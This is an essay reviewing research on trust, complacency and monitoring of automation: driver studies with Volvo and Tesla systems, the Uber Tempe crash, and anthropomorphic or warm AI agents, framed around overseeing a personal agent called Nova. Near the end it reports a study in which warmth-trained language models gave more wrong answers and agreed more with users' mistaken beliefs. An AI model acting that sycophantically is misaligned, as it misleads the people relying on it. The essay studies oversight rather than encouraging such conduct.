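Eye trackers allow a more direct test of the third premise. In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, Hergeth and colleagues (2016) had 35 people do a visually demanding side task in a simulated self-driving car. People who said they trusted the automation more monitored it less often. Those whose trust grew during the session also tended to monitor less over time. In *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, Walker and colleagues (2019) likewise found that people with higher trust in an automated vehicle watched the road less and attended more to another task.

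Patton's dissertation collected correlations of this kind from published studies. The average correlation between trust and reliance was 0.15, with individual results from −0.23 to 0.71. At that average, differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in reliance. The average correlation between trust and monitoring was stronger, at −0.31, so trust accounts for about 10% of the differences in monitoring. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, a correlation of −0.31 implies that the more trusting of two people monitors less about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if trust and monitoring were unrelated.

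Patton's monitoring average has very little data behind it.

| Study | People | What counted as monitoring | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hergeth and colleagues, general trust in automation | 35 | Looking at the automation | −0.25 |
| Hergeth and colleagues, trust in the situation | The same 35 | Looking at the automation | −0.27 |
| Muir and Moray | 6 | Watching the plant's automation | −0.41 |
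| Pak and colleagues, 2012 | 45 | Opening extra information | +0.35 |

The −0.31 figure is the plain average of the first three rows, so the six plant operators count for half as much as the 35 drivers. Counting each person once gives about −0.28, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.54 to 0.03. The true correlation could therefore be substantial or close to zero.

Patton left out the study in the last row because its participants had to click to see extra information before accepting or rejecting an aid's advice, which takes more effort than glancing. In that study, people who trusted the aid more opened more information. Patton had a sound reason to separate clicking from glancing, but opening a session transcript is much more like clicking. Including the study, and again counting each person once, brings the average to about +0.05. These studies don't establish that trust reduces the kind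 of checking that catches an agent's mistakes.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of the review, also found a low average correlation between trust and reliance. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, people's trust ratings rose twice as fast as their reliance as the system became more reliable. Someone who says they trust an agent much more than last year may therefore rely on it only a little more.

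### Why answers and actions diverge

Some of the gap comes from comparing different people. One volunteer may rate a satisfactory pump 5 out of 10 and another may rate it 9, even if both use it equally often. In Patton's table, the correlations between trust and use across the 18 people in Lee and Moray's 1992 study are slightly negative, from −0.17 to −0.23. But models of the same people from run to run on the same plant fitted well.

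The third premise concerns whether this operator would look less if they trusted Nova more, which is a change within one person. Comparisons between people may understate that effect, while changes in one person over time are hard to interpret because many things change together. In *Automation to autonomy*, Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025) found that as people gained experience with an automated agent, their trust rose and they looked less at the task it handled, whatever characteristics the experimenters gave the agent. Growing trust might explain the decline in looking, but so might fatigue or learning to monitor the task with fewer glances.

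Causation could also run the other way. According to Patton, Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1989 that people come to trust what they depend on because they want to trust it. An operator who has no time to check Nova might prefer to believe that it doesn't need checking.

Heavier workload can reduce monitoring even when trust does not increase. Patton summarizes a 2017 experiment by Zhang and Yang in which people looked less at the automated task when they had more to do, although their trust stayed the same. In a 2018 study by Karpinsky and colleagues, people under heavier workload looked less even though they trusted the automation less. A busy operator may therefore monitor an agent less even while starting to doubt it.

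*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a flight simulation in which 17 US military aviators were given automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust after each trial predicted how much they used it. They handed over some kinds of task more than others, and were more likely to accept a prompt to switch the automation on when their workload was high. The sample is too small to rule out a correlation as small as Patton's, but the results make a strong one less likely.

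Questionnaires are also imprecise. Researchers have used more than 30 measures of trust, and many are given only once, at the end of a session, and cover the system as a whole. Random error in measuring either trust or monitoring pulls the correlation between them towards zero. If both scores had a reliability of 0.7 (where 1 would mean no random error), a true correlation of −0.44 would appear as −0.31. Better measurement might therefore reveal a stronger link, but the plant experiments still wouldn't be evidence about friendship.

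A 2021 study by Bowden and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct causal test in Patton's review. It changed how reliable people thought the automation was without changing its actual reliability, and trust and reliance changed together. Trust can therefore probably change behaviour even when the system stays the same, at least when the trust comes from a belief about performance. The third premise looks plausible for that kind of trust, though the effect on glances is modest and the effect on log reading is unknown. The premise has little support so far for affection or for confidence in an agent's good intentions.

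### Calibration

An operator can reasonably monitor an agent less if it has become more reliable. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between trust and a system's actual capability. People tend to misuse a system they trust beyond its capability and to leave a useful one switched off if they trust it too little. As an example of excessive trust, they cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation failed, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

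Trust also has to be calibrated separately for each task. Nova may file newsletters almost perfectly and still be poor at judging which clients are angry. An operator who has the same level of trust in Nova for both jobs will trust it too much at one or too little at the other, even if that level is right on average. Giving Nova a single name and personality could plausibly encourage this, since the operator may then judge Nova as a whole instead of task by task.

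*I can assure you […] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, reports Muir's observation that people could learn to trust an unreliable system if it was consistent. Such trust can be sensible. If Nova always misfiles PDF attachments and never anything else, the operator can deal with the PDFs and leave the rest alone. But this trust can mislead the operator if Nova starts making different errors.

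Patton doubts that calibrating trust is enough, because people with well-calibrated trust may still rely on a system too much or too little. An operator might know that Nova gets one client email in fifty wrong and still never check its emails. It is therefore safer to judge whether operators check the agent as much as the evidence warrants than to ask them how much they trust it.

An operator who has checked *n* similar actions and found no mistakes can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. After forty correct invoices, Nova could still be misfiling about one in fourteen. The upper limit falls to one in a hundred after three hundred correct invoices. As the limit falls, the operator can reasonably wait longer between checks, as the optimal observer would, provided that the operator can correct any mistakes later.

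Only actions that the operator has checked count towards *n*. Three hundred invoices that drew no complaints may include several errors that nobody has noticed yet. The actions counted must also be of the same kind and performed by the same system. If the underlying model changes, *n* returns to zero, however long the operator has used the agent under the same name.

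## How drivers' attention changes over weeks with automation

People ran the simulated milk plants and spacecraft for a few hours, with an experimenter nearby. Operators of personal agents are on their own for months, usually without training. Drivers of partly automated cars are in a similar position, and researchers have put cameras in their cars to see what they do.

In partial automation, such as Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot, the car controls its speed, keeps its distance from the vehicle in front and steers to stay in its lane. The driver must watch the road the whole time and take over when the system meets something it can't handle, sometimes without warning. Adaptive cruise control manages speed and distance but leaves the steering to the driver.

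### Four weeks in a borrowed Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and MIT ran one of the few trials that followed drivers for weeks. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports on ten volunteers who used a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Cameras recorded when they handled a phone or the car's screen, and when they took both hands off the wheel. The longer they used Pilot Assist, which helps steer the car, the more likely they were to do these things. With cruise control alone, they were about as engaged as in manual driving, or more so, perhaps because they still had to steer.

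The trial's headline numbers need care because IIHS found coding errors in the Volvo footage after announcing them. According to the correction at the top of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month of Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed the same group again in *Rinse and repeat* and also found a figure of 17, but for Pilot Assist compared with manual driving in the last two weeks. Compared with their first two weeks of Pilot Assist, the drivers' odds of going hands-free were about ten times as high.

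Both ratios come from very little driving. For all ten people together, the usable highway footage contains 1.6 hours of Pilot Assist from the first two weeks and one hour from the last two weeks. Hands-free driving rose from 0.5% of Pilot Assist time to 6.2%, or from about half a minute to just under four minutes.

The 2024 analysis added two groups, of ten and nine drivers, and also counted eating and grooming as distractions. The table shows how much of their highway driving time people spent on tasks that needed their eyes and hands. The last column gives each group's average recorded Pilot Assist time per driver.

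| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist per driver, weeks 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 10 minutes |
| B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 14 minutes |
| C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 2 hours |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it and later more distracted, although in the last two weeks the difference was statistically clear only for group B. Group C was distracted for about a third of its Pilot Assist time from the beginning. The published version of the analysis, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that group C adapted faster because it drove so much on the roads where the system works well. The last column makes this plausible,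 because group C's drivers could have gone through a cautious stage in their first few days, while the others had hardly tried the system after two weeks. But group C also had newer software and a training session that emphasized the benefits of the automation, so the trial can't separate these explanations.

If hours of use matter more than weeks of ownership, someone who uses an agent all day might stop being careful within a weekend, even without treating it as a companion. Drivers became less attentive with Pilot Assist even though, unlike the car in a well-known simulator experiment, it doesn't talk to them.

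### Where drivers look

MIT researchers also studied Tesla drivers on ordinary highways. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) analysed drivers' glances around 290 occasions when they switched Autopilot off in non-critical situations. Drivers' glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on. The longest and most frequent were down or towards the centre of the dashboard and had nothing to do with driving. Of these, 22% lasted more than two seconds. A car at 62 miles an hour travels about 55 metres in two seconds. Drivers did not compensate by looking at the road for longer in between.

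Part of this difference may come from the road, since drivers often take over for an exit or a difficult stretch, which calls for more attention anyway. The moment when drivers switch Autopilot on is therefore a useful check. *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing traffic, found that they looked down and at the centre of the dashboard more as soon as they switched it on, and that the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. A change that quick can't be a vigilance decrement. More likely, the owners had learned on earlier drives that they could look away.

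The pattern holds across a larger body of research. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants, about half of them on real roads. People were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when partial automation was on, but their mental workload was no different from when they drove manually. This fits the attentional account of complacency.

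None of these studies shows that the extra distraction caused more crashes. Reagan and colleagues consider it unclear whether drivers are safer with or without partial automation, since the automation may compensate for some of the inattention. An agent could likewise compensate for some of its operator's inattention if it makes fewer mistakes than the operator would.

### Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel

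In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 106 Volvo employees supervise an automated car on a Swedish test track. The car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h and drove almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the vehicle in front swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable car. The driver had glimpsed the obstacle across a bend more than ten seconds earlier and now had about three seconds to avoid it.

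The first 30 people received short instructions and no reminders to pay attention, and their car braked by itself at the end. During the half hour, 11 of them looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time. The longest lapse lasted nearly 40 seconds. One person was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other 76 had to avoid the obstacle themselves. All of them had read or heard that the car had limitations and that they were responsible for intervening, and 60 had received detailed training that included being told the car did not detect objects on the road. They also got a warning if they looked away for too long. The warnings helped keep their eyes on the road 93% of the time shortly before the obstacle, compared with 76% in the first group, but 21 of these drivers (28%) still hit it.

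Half of the 60 trained drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of these 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who could take their hands off. Seven of the nine had their hands on the wheel in the seconds before the collision. Many of the drivers who crashed had waited too long for the car to deal with the obstacle. One said, "At first I thought, no it might handle this".

A driver watching the road can see a bag in the lane, but to act in time, the driver also has to realize that the car won't steer around it. A driver whose car has driven perfectly for half an hour has little reason to expect this, even after a class on the car's limitations.

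For *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues used the existing videos of the 76 drivers to time their reactions. After the drive, 46 people reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle, including all 21 who crashed. None of the 26 people with low trust crashed. The typical low-trust driver began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.1 seconds for the typical high-trust driver.

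People rated their trust after the event, so the ratings are weaker evidence that trust is dangerous than they seem. Someone who has just driven into a rubbish bag without steering may well explain it by saying that they trusted the car. People also had good reasons to trust it in this setting. They worked for the manufacturer, a safety driver sat in the back, and some said afterwards that hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous. The 28% crash rate is therefore a poor guide to real roads.

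The third premise is that trust lowers monitoring. The experiment adds that trust may also delay action when drivers monitor well, which is closer to automation bias than to complacency. Monitoring still mattered on the test track. Pipkorn and colleagues cite another analysis in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour.

Seeing the car make a mistake didn't help much either. In one of the experiments, the car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Five of the 16 later hit the rubbish bag, a share similar to that in the groups that saw no drift, although those groups received more training. As in the spacecraft experiments, practice with one kind of failure may not carry over to another.

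### Out of the loop

A driver who is steering and watching the road is "in the loop". One who watches while the car drives is "on the loop", and one who has stopped watching is "out of the loop". People who have to take back a task after a period of automation are slower to notice trouble and worse at dealing with it than people who did the task throughout. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Watching does not fully solve it, because most of the drivers who crashed on the test track were on the loop when the obstacle appeared. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers also began to respond to hazards later with hands-off automation than in manual driving.

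Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained in 1983 why better automation can make this problem worse. Her article "Ironies of Automation" was mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, including noticing when the automation has gone wrong. The operator gets little practice because the machine does the routine work, but has to take over when conditions are unusual and skill matters most. If Nova handles someone's tax correspondence for two years, its owner will probably have to take over when the tax office disputes something, after forgetting how most of the work is done.

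Bainbridge also pointed out that if a machine decides faster or better than a person can, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. People who supervise an agent that reads 200 emails in a minute are already in this position.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared more automation with less, to test the trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure. They ranked a system as more automated if it took on later stages of a job or did more of the work within a stage. The stages were gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. More automation went with better performance while everything worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the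 job by hand (−0.34). People also tended to understand less of what was going on as automation increased (−0.29).

The benefit is better established than the harm, because only nine of the experiments measured how people performed after a failure. Still, the harm seemed most likely when the machine went from interpreting information to choosing what to do. For Nova, this is the step from reporting that six emails look like receipts to deciding to archive them.

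Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their experiments reasonably, but doubt that results like these can predict how people will perform with any fairly complex system. An agent with a browser, a mailbox and command-line access is surely such a system. The trade-off is a good reason to be careful about letting Nova choose actions, but an operator can't use it to predict how much worse their oversight will be.

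### A paid monitor in Tempe

People might monitor a machine better if it were their job, but employing someone to do it does not always prevent accidents. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and intervene if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce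 the force of the impact. It described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

A camera had recorded the operator's neglect before the crash, so this diagnosis doesn't rest on hindsight alone. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of adequate measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its managers could have reviewed video of the operators at work but rarely did.

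The managers' neglect is in some ways more instructive than the driver's. Like the driver, they had to monitor something that usually went well, and they stopped reviewing the video. The operator of a personal agent has both roles, so a hobbyist who stops reading transcripts has no colleague to notice.

### Learning to satisfy the reminder

Cars with partial automation usually remind drivers to pay attention. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people through their first month with Autopilot in a Tesla Model 3. The car checked whether drivers were holding the steering wheel by measuring the force on it. If it detected no force for too long, it showed a message and a flashing light on the screen, then sounded warning tones if the driver didn't respond. If the driver still didn't respond, the car slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot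 for the rest of the trip.

The drivers received 3,858 reminders in about 12,000 miles, or one every three miles. By the fourth week, reminders that ended at the first stage were 26% more frequent per mile than in the first week, while reminders that went past it were 64% less frequent. Drivers had learned roughly how long they could leave the wheel alone and what would stop the reminder. After a reminder ended, they took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner than in the first week. The share of time around first-stage reminders that they spent looking away from the road rose by nine percentage points, as did the share they spent doing things unrelated to driving.

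Most drivers stopped the reminder by nudging the wheel, and about one nudge in twenty came from a knee or another part of the body. In the interview study *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a Tesla driver recalled a few times when "I forgot to do the nudging" while listening to music or talking on the phone. By then, nudging had apparently become a chore separate from watching the road.

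The reminders had other faults. In about half of the first-stage cases where the researchers could see the driver's hands, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't pressing hard enough. The message also appeared on the central screen, so the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% before the reminder to 56% during it, then recovered to 74% afterward.

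Even so, the reminders probably helped. Long lapses became rarer, and lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, which suggests a strict limit may matter most for a few people. But the study had no comparison group without reminders, so nobody knows how inattentive the 14 drivers would otherwise have become.

Volvo made its hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent before group C drove its cars. Group C's hands-free spells with Pilot Assist lasted about four seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for group A in its last two weeks. But group C was also the most distracted. Hands-on-wheel warnings may change where drivers put their hands without making them more attentive, though the groups differed in too many ways to be sure. Reagan and colleagues recommend monitoring the position of the driver's head or eyes instead.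 That would be an improvement, but more than a quarter of the test-track drivers crashed even though they had reminders based on where they looked.

An agent's approval prompts could fail the same way as the steering-wheel reminder. The software registers a tap on "allow once" whether or not the operator has read the prompt, and an operator who sees 30 prompts a day will learn to tap quickly. A prompt that made the operator type an email recipient's name would be harder to answer without reading, at least until operators learned to copy the name without thinking.

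### From the driver's seat to the inbox

Supervising a car is harder than supervising most of what an agent does because drivers have less time to react. Drivers on the test track had three seconds to avoid the obstacle, while an operator usually has days to refile a misfiled invoice, so being slow to take over matters much less. Operators can't unsend an email, but an approval prompt lets them take as long as they want to read it before it goes out.

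Drivers are also in the car whenever the automation is running. Even with a phone in hand, they can feel the car brake and may see it drift towards another lane. Nova's operator may be asleep or at work while it runs, and gets no such cues. Even a conscientious operator spends nearly all day not watching, so the drivers' percentages can't be applied to people who run agents. Operators could still follow the same trend, from caution in the first hours to neglect after a period without problems. To test this, researchers could record how often people open their agent's transcripts in the first week and in the fourth.

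Many drivers look away from the road even though they risk their lives by doing so. An operator who risks only an awkward call with a client has less reason to keep watching, so neglect of agents could easily be worse. Some of that neglect would be sensible, but the operator isn't always the one harmed by a mistake. The person who died in Tempe was outside the car, and if Nova leaks a client's file, the client suffers without having had any say in how closely the operator was watching.

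## Anthropomorphism, rapport and their effect on trust

Drivers stopped watching the road even in cars that had no name and never spoke to them. If operators watch a companion agent even less closely than a plain one, the friendship must add something to ordinary complacency, and the second premise is that it adds trust. Most of the relevant experiments measured trust after making a machine more human-like, not after letting people get to know it.

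### Four meanings of anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism, strictly speaking, is the belief that something nonhuman has intentions, feelings or character. People also use the word for a product's human-like design, for social behaviour towards a machine, such as politeness, and for attachment to it. These often occur together, but any one can occur without the others.

An operator might fill in a name and an emoji during setup because the file has blanks for them, then never think about the character again. The agent's design is human-like, but the operator sends it curt commands and would readily replace it with a better one. Another operator might delete the character and leave the agent nameless, but become convinced from reading its transcripts that it has plans of its own. This operator believes the agent has a mind and dislikes it.

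A person may type "please" and "thank you" to a command-line tool while insisting that it's only software. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, and that they denied being polite. People can also become attached to a tool without talking to it or believing it has a mind. Someone who has run the same clumsy mail script for ten years may be sorry to retire it, as some people are about a robot vacuum cleaner.

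These differences could affect oversight in opposite directions. An operator who suspects the agent of plotting will probably read every transcript, while one who is polite to it may feel that reading them is rude. Rapport, the subject of the second premise, is closest to attachment. Experimenters usually vary the design, because it is the easiest of the four to change in a laboratory, and then ask participants how human the machine seemed.

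### Who sees a mind, and when

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes a theory of when people anthropomorphize. People know far more about people than about anything else, and they use this knowledge when something resembles a person closely enough. They also want to explain and predict what things around them do, and assuming that a thing has intentions is a quick way to do so. Finally, people want company, so the theory predicts that those who lack it will more readily see human traits in a machine.

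People have many reasons to see a mind in a personal agent. Nova writes fluent sentences in the first person. When it archives seven invoices for no obvious reason, "it thought they were receipts" is a natural and roughly correct explanation. An operator alone at two in the morning may also be glad to have something to talk to.

If the theory is right, operators who befriend their agents probably differed from other operators before they installed one. An unpredictable agent should also seem more human than a dependable one. A survey could therefore find that the operators who see their agents as most human also miss the most mistakes, because those agents make more of them.

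Some people anthropomorphize more readily than others. Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010), in *Who Sees Human?*, developed a measure of this tendency and found that it predicted how much people trusted an agent and how much responsibility they placed on it. But the trust result came from hypothetical scenarios, and people who see minds in machines may differ from others in many ways. To show that anthropomorphism raises trust, an experimenter has to make the same machine seem more human to some people than to others.

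### A car called Iris

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) tried this in a driving simulator in *The Mind in the Machine*. They randomly assigned 100 people to three groups. The first group drove an ordinary car. The second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The third had the same self-driving car, but the experimenters called it Iris, referred to it as female and played recordings of a human voice reading the script.

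After driving for about six minutes, everyone answered eight questions about trust, such as how confident they were that the car would drive the next course safely. On that course, another vehicle pulled out and hit all but one of them, in a crash the experimenters had made practically unavoidable. The experimenters reasoned that people who trusted the car would stay calmer, so they compared each person's heart rate in the 20 seconds after the collision with an earlier baseline, and had students rate from video how startled each person looked.

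The table shows each group's average. Trust, calmness, liking and blame are on standardized scales, where zero is roughly the average for all participants.

| Measure | Ordinary car | Nameless self-driving car | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like mental abilities (0–10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Trust, from the questionnaire | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness after the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
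| Liking | −0.49 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Blame for the vehicle and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Time spent looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Waytz and colleagues combined the questionnaire and calmness measures into one trust score, which was higher for Iris than for the nameless self-driving car. On the questionnaire alone, the difference was about 0.3 standard deviations and not statistically significant (p = 0.14), but with only about 33 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

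The clear difference was in calmness, which may not be a sign of trust after a crash, because the car could no longer do anything about the collision. A voice that people have been listening to may also soothe them whether or not they think the car drives well. The heart-rate and startle scores were only weakly correlated (0.28), so they may not have measured the same thing.

I also have doubts about how the experiment measured anthropomorphism. Participants rated how smart the car was, and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate what was about to happen and plan a route. Someone could rate a good navigation system highly on most of these without imagining that it had a mind. Waytz and colleagues argue that a machine that seems to have a mind also seems more competent, and that people therefore trust it more. Their statistics fit this account, but rating how well a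 car can plan a route is already partly rating its competence, so it isn't surprising that the ratings correlated with trust.

People blamed Iris less for the crash than they blamed the nameless self-driving car. Such leniency could matter when an operator has to decide whether a misfiled invoice was bad luck or a fault in the agent. In the experiment, however, the other driver was clearly at fault, so the leniency was justified. The experiment doesn't show whether people would also have excused Iris for a mistake of its own.

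The closest measure of monitoring was how long people looked away from the simulator, and the name and voice made no difference to it. But people in both self-driving groups looked away less than 3% of the time, which left little room for a difference to appear. They also had only about six minutes to become careless, compared with weeks for the Volvo drivers.

### Trust that survives mistakes

A personality may have more effect after something has gone wrong. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, an effect the researchers call trust resilience. The effect was stronger when people faced more uncertainty.

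Losing trust slowly could harm oversight more than starting with too much trust. Suppose a new plug-in makes Nova misfile one client email a week, and two operators each start checking daily once their trust falls below 5 out of 10. The first begins at 9 and loses two points with each mistake. The second begins at 7 but is fond of Nova and loses only half a point each time. The first starts checking daily after three mistakes, and the second after five.

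This example assumes that both operators notice every mistake. If the operator who is fond of the agent keeps checking less often, the delay will be even longer. Resilient trust could also weaken the best remedy for complacency in the spacecraft experiments, which was to let people experience a failure.

In these experiments the advice was getting worse, so people whose trust held up were slow to respond to good evidence. Resilient trust is sometimes sensible, since an operator who gives up a useful agent over one misfiled receipt is overreacting.

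When de Visser and colleagues added human-like attempts to repair trust, the differences between the advisers largely disappeared. Language models commonly apologize for mistakes and promise to do better, whether or not they have a name. A plain agent may therefore keep its operator's trust after a mistake about as well as Nova does, in which case deleting the character from SOUL.md would not solve the problem.

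*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* reports a later attempt to reproduce trust resilience, which found little evidence of it for any of the four agents tested. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from the agents, which were presented as a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. For each word, people guessed alone, saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and gave a final answer. The recommendations went from always right to always wrong, and trust fell differently for different agents. Each person worked with all four agents, so someone who had watched one deteriorate may have expected the same of the next, which would make resilience harder to detect.

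Asking people for a guess before and after they see the agent's recommendation is a good way to separate trust from reliance. The rating measures trust, while switching to the agent's answer measures reliance.

### Human-like machines that people trust no more

In 2021, Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch combined 78 studies of human-like design in robots, with about 6,000 participants. On average, human-like features had a medium-sized positive effect. This average isn't an estimate of the effect on trust, because it combines many outcomes, most of them about how people perceived the robot. The researchers found no benefit for perceived safety or task performance. Human-like design helped most consistently with social robots. It's hard to know which of these results applies to Nova, which is used for both companionship and clerical work and has no body.

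Simple human-like cues may not make an automated agent seem human. *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, by Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley, found that such cues also failed to improve trust in the agent.

People may also believe a machine that they don't much trust. *Do not fear your robot overlords*, a thesis, reports two experiments in which people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot, that contained misleading details. Whether the robot looked human, mechanical or like a blend of the two made no difference to how far the statement misled people, even when the experimenters drew attention to how much people trusted it. Measuring whether people adopted the machine's errors comes closer to measuring reliance than a trust rating does.

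*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test, in which 2,400 people in six countries chatted for four or five minutes about everyday topics such as food. The chatbots all ran on GPT-4o, but their designs differed. Some had a name (Alex, in English), a human emoji, an informal style and response times that varied like a person's. Some expressed warmth and empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. Others had both sets of features or neither.

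People rated the version with both sets of features about 0.4 points more human-like, on a five-point scale, than the version with neither, and they sent it more messages. But they didn't rate it as more competent or intelligent. They also didn't entrust it with more points in a trust game, in which a player decides how many points to hand to a partner who may or may not give a fair share back. The average difference between the two versions was almost exactly zero, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 0.2 standard deviations.

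Some countries differed from the average. Brazilian participants reported more trust in a more human-like chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust when the chatbot had the human-like design without the added warmth. These results are tentative because each version had only about 100 users per country.

The trust game recorded behaviour with something at stake, but handing over points is not the same as leaving invoices unchecked. Experiments that introduce an AI system as an "employee" come closer to the latter. The game mainly tests faith in a partner's goodwill, which is the kind of trust a likeable personality ought to raise most easily. A warm chatbot with a name didn't raise it, which counts against the second premise.

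The simulator and chatbot experiments had different results for perceived competence. People thought Iris was more capable than the nameless car, but they didn't think Alex was more competent than the plain chatbot. This difference matters for monitoring because, in the eye-tracking experiments that Sato, Inman and colleagues combined, only trust in a system's performance was associated with looking at the task less.

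Part of the explanation may be that the nameless car had no voice, whereas every version of the chatbot could hold a conversation. A personal agent can also converse with or without a character, so the chatbot experiment is the better guide to what a character adds. On this evidence, a name and a friendly manner alone probably do little to raise an operator's trust.

An earlier study in the same project may explain why a name adds so little. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not. In their own words, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% mentioned whether it understood their point of view and 23% mentioned its speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious on a questionnaire. An agent without a character file would share much of what made the chatbot seem human.

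### Warmth and agreement

A four-minute chat about food is not much like a friendship. An operator who talks to Nova for weeks may get sympathy and agreement from it, find that it remembers earlier conversations, and start to confide in it.

Warmth can affect the operator, and it can also make the agent less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had a model rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then tested the original and warm versions of the models on general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average.

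The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. Yet the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. An operator who tried out a warm agent on routine questions might therefore see nothing wrong. The researchers also trained three models to be cold, and these did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth caused the gap, not the extra training.

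Operators who edit SOUL.md change only the model's instructions, and the researchers tried this too. The earlier version of their paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the instruction they used, which told the model to write "as if you were their closest and most supportive friend". The instruction had a smaller and less consistent effect than training, although one model's error rate rose by up to 14 points when users stated a wrong belief.

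These experiments measured the models' errors, not people's trust or reliance. They matter here because a warmer agent may deserve less trust. Warmth training raised error rates by an average of 60% relative to the original models. If Nova's filing mistakes rose by the same proportion, the best interval between checks in the mailbox example would shrink from two days to about a day and a half. This is only an illustration, because filing email is very different from answering quiz questions and the models are now old. But an operator who makes an agent warmer without checking it more often may already be checking too little.

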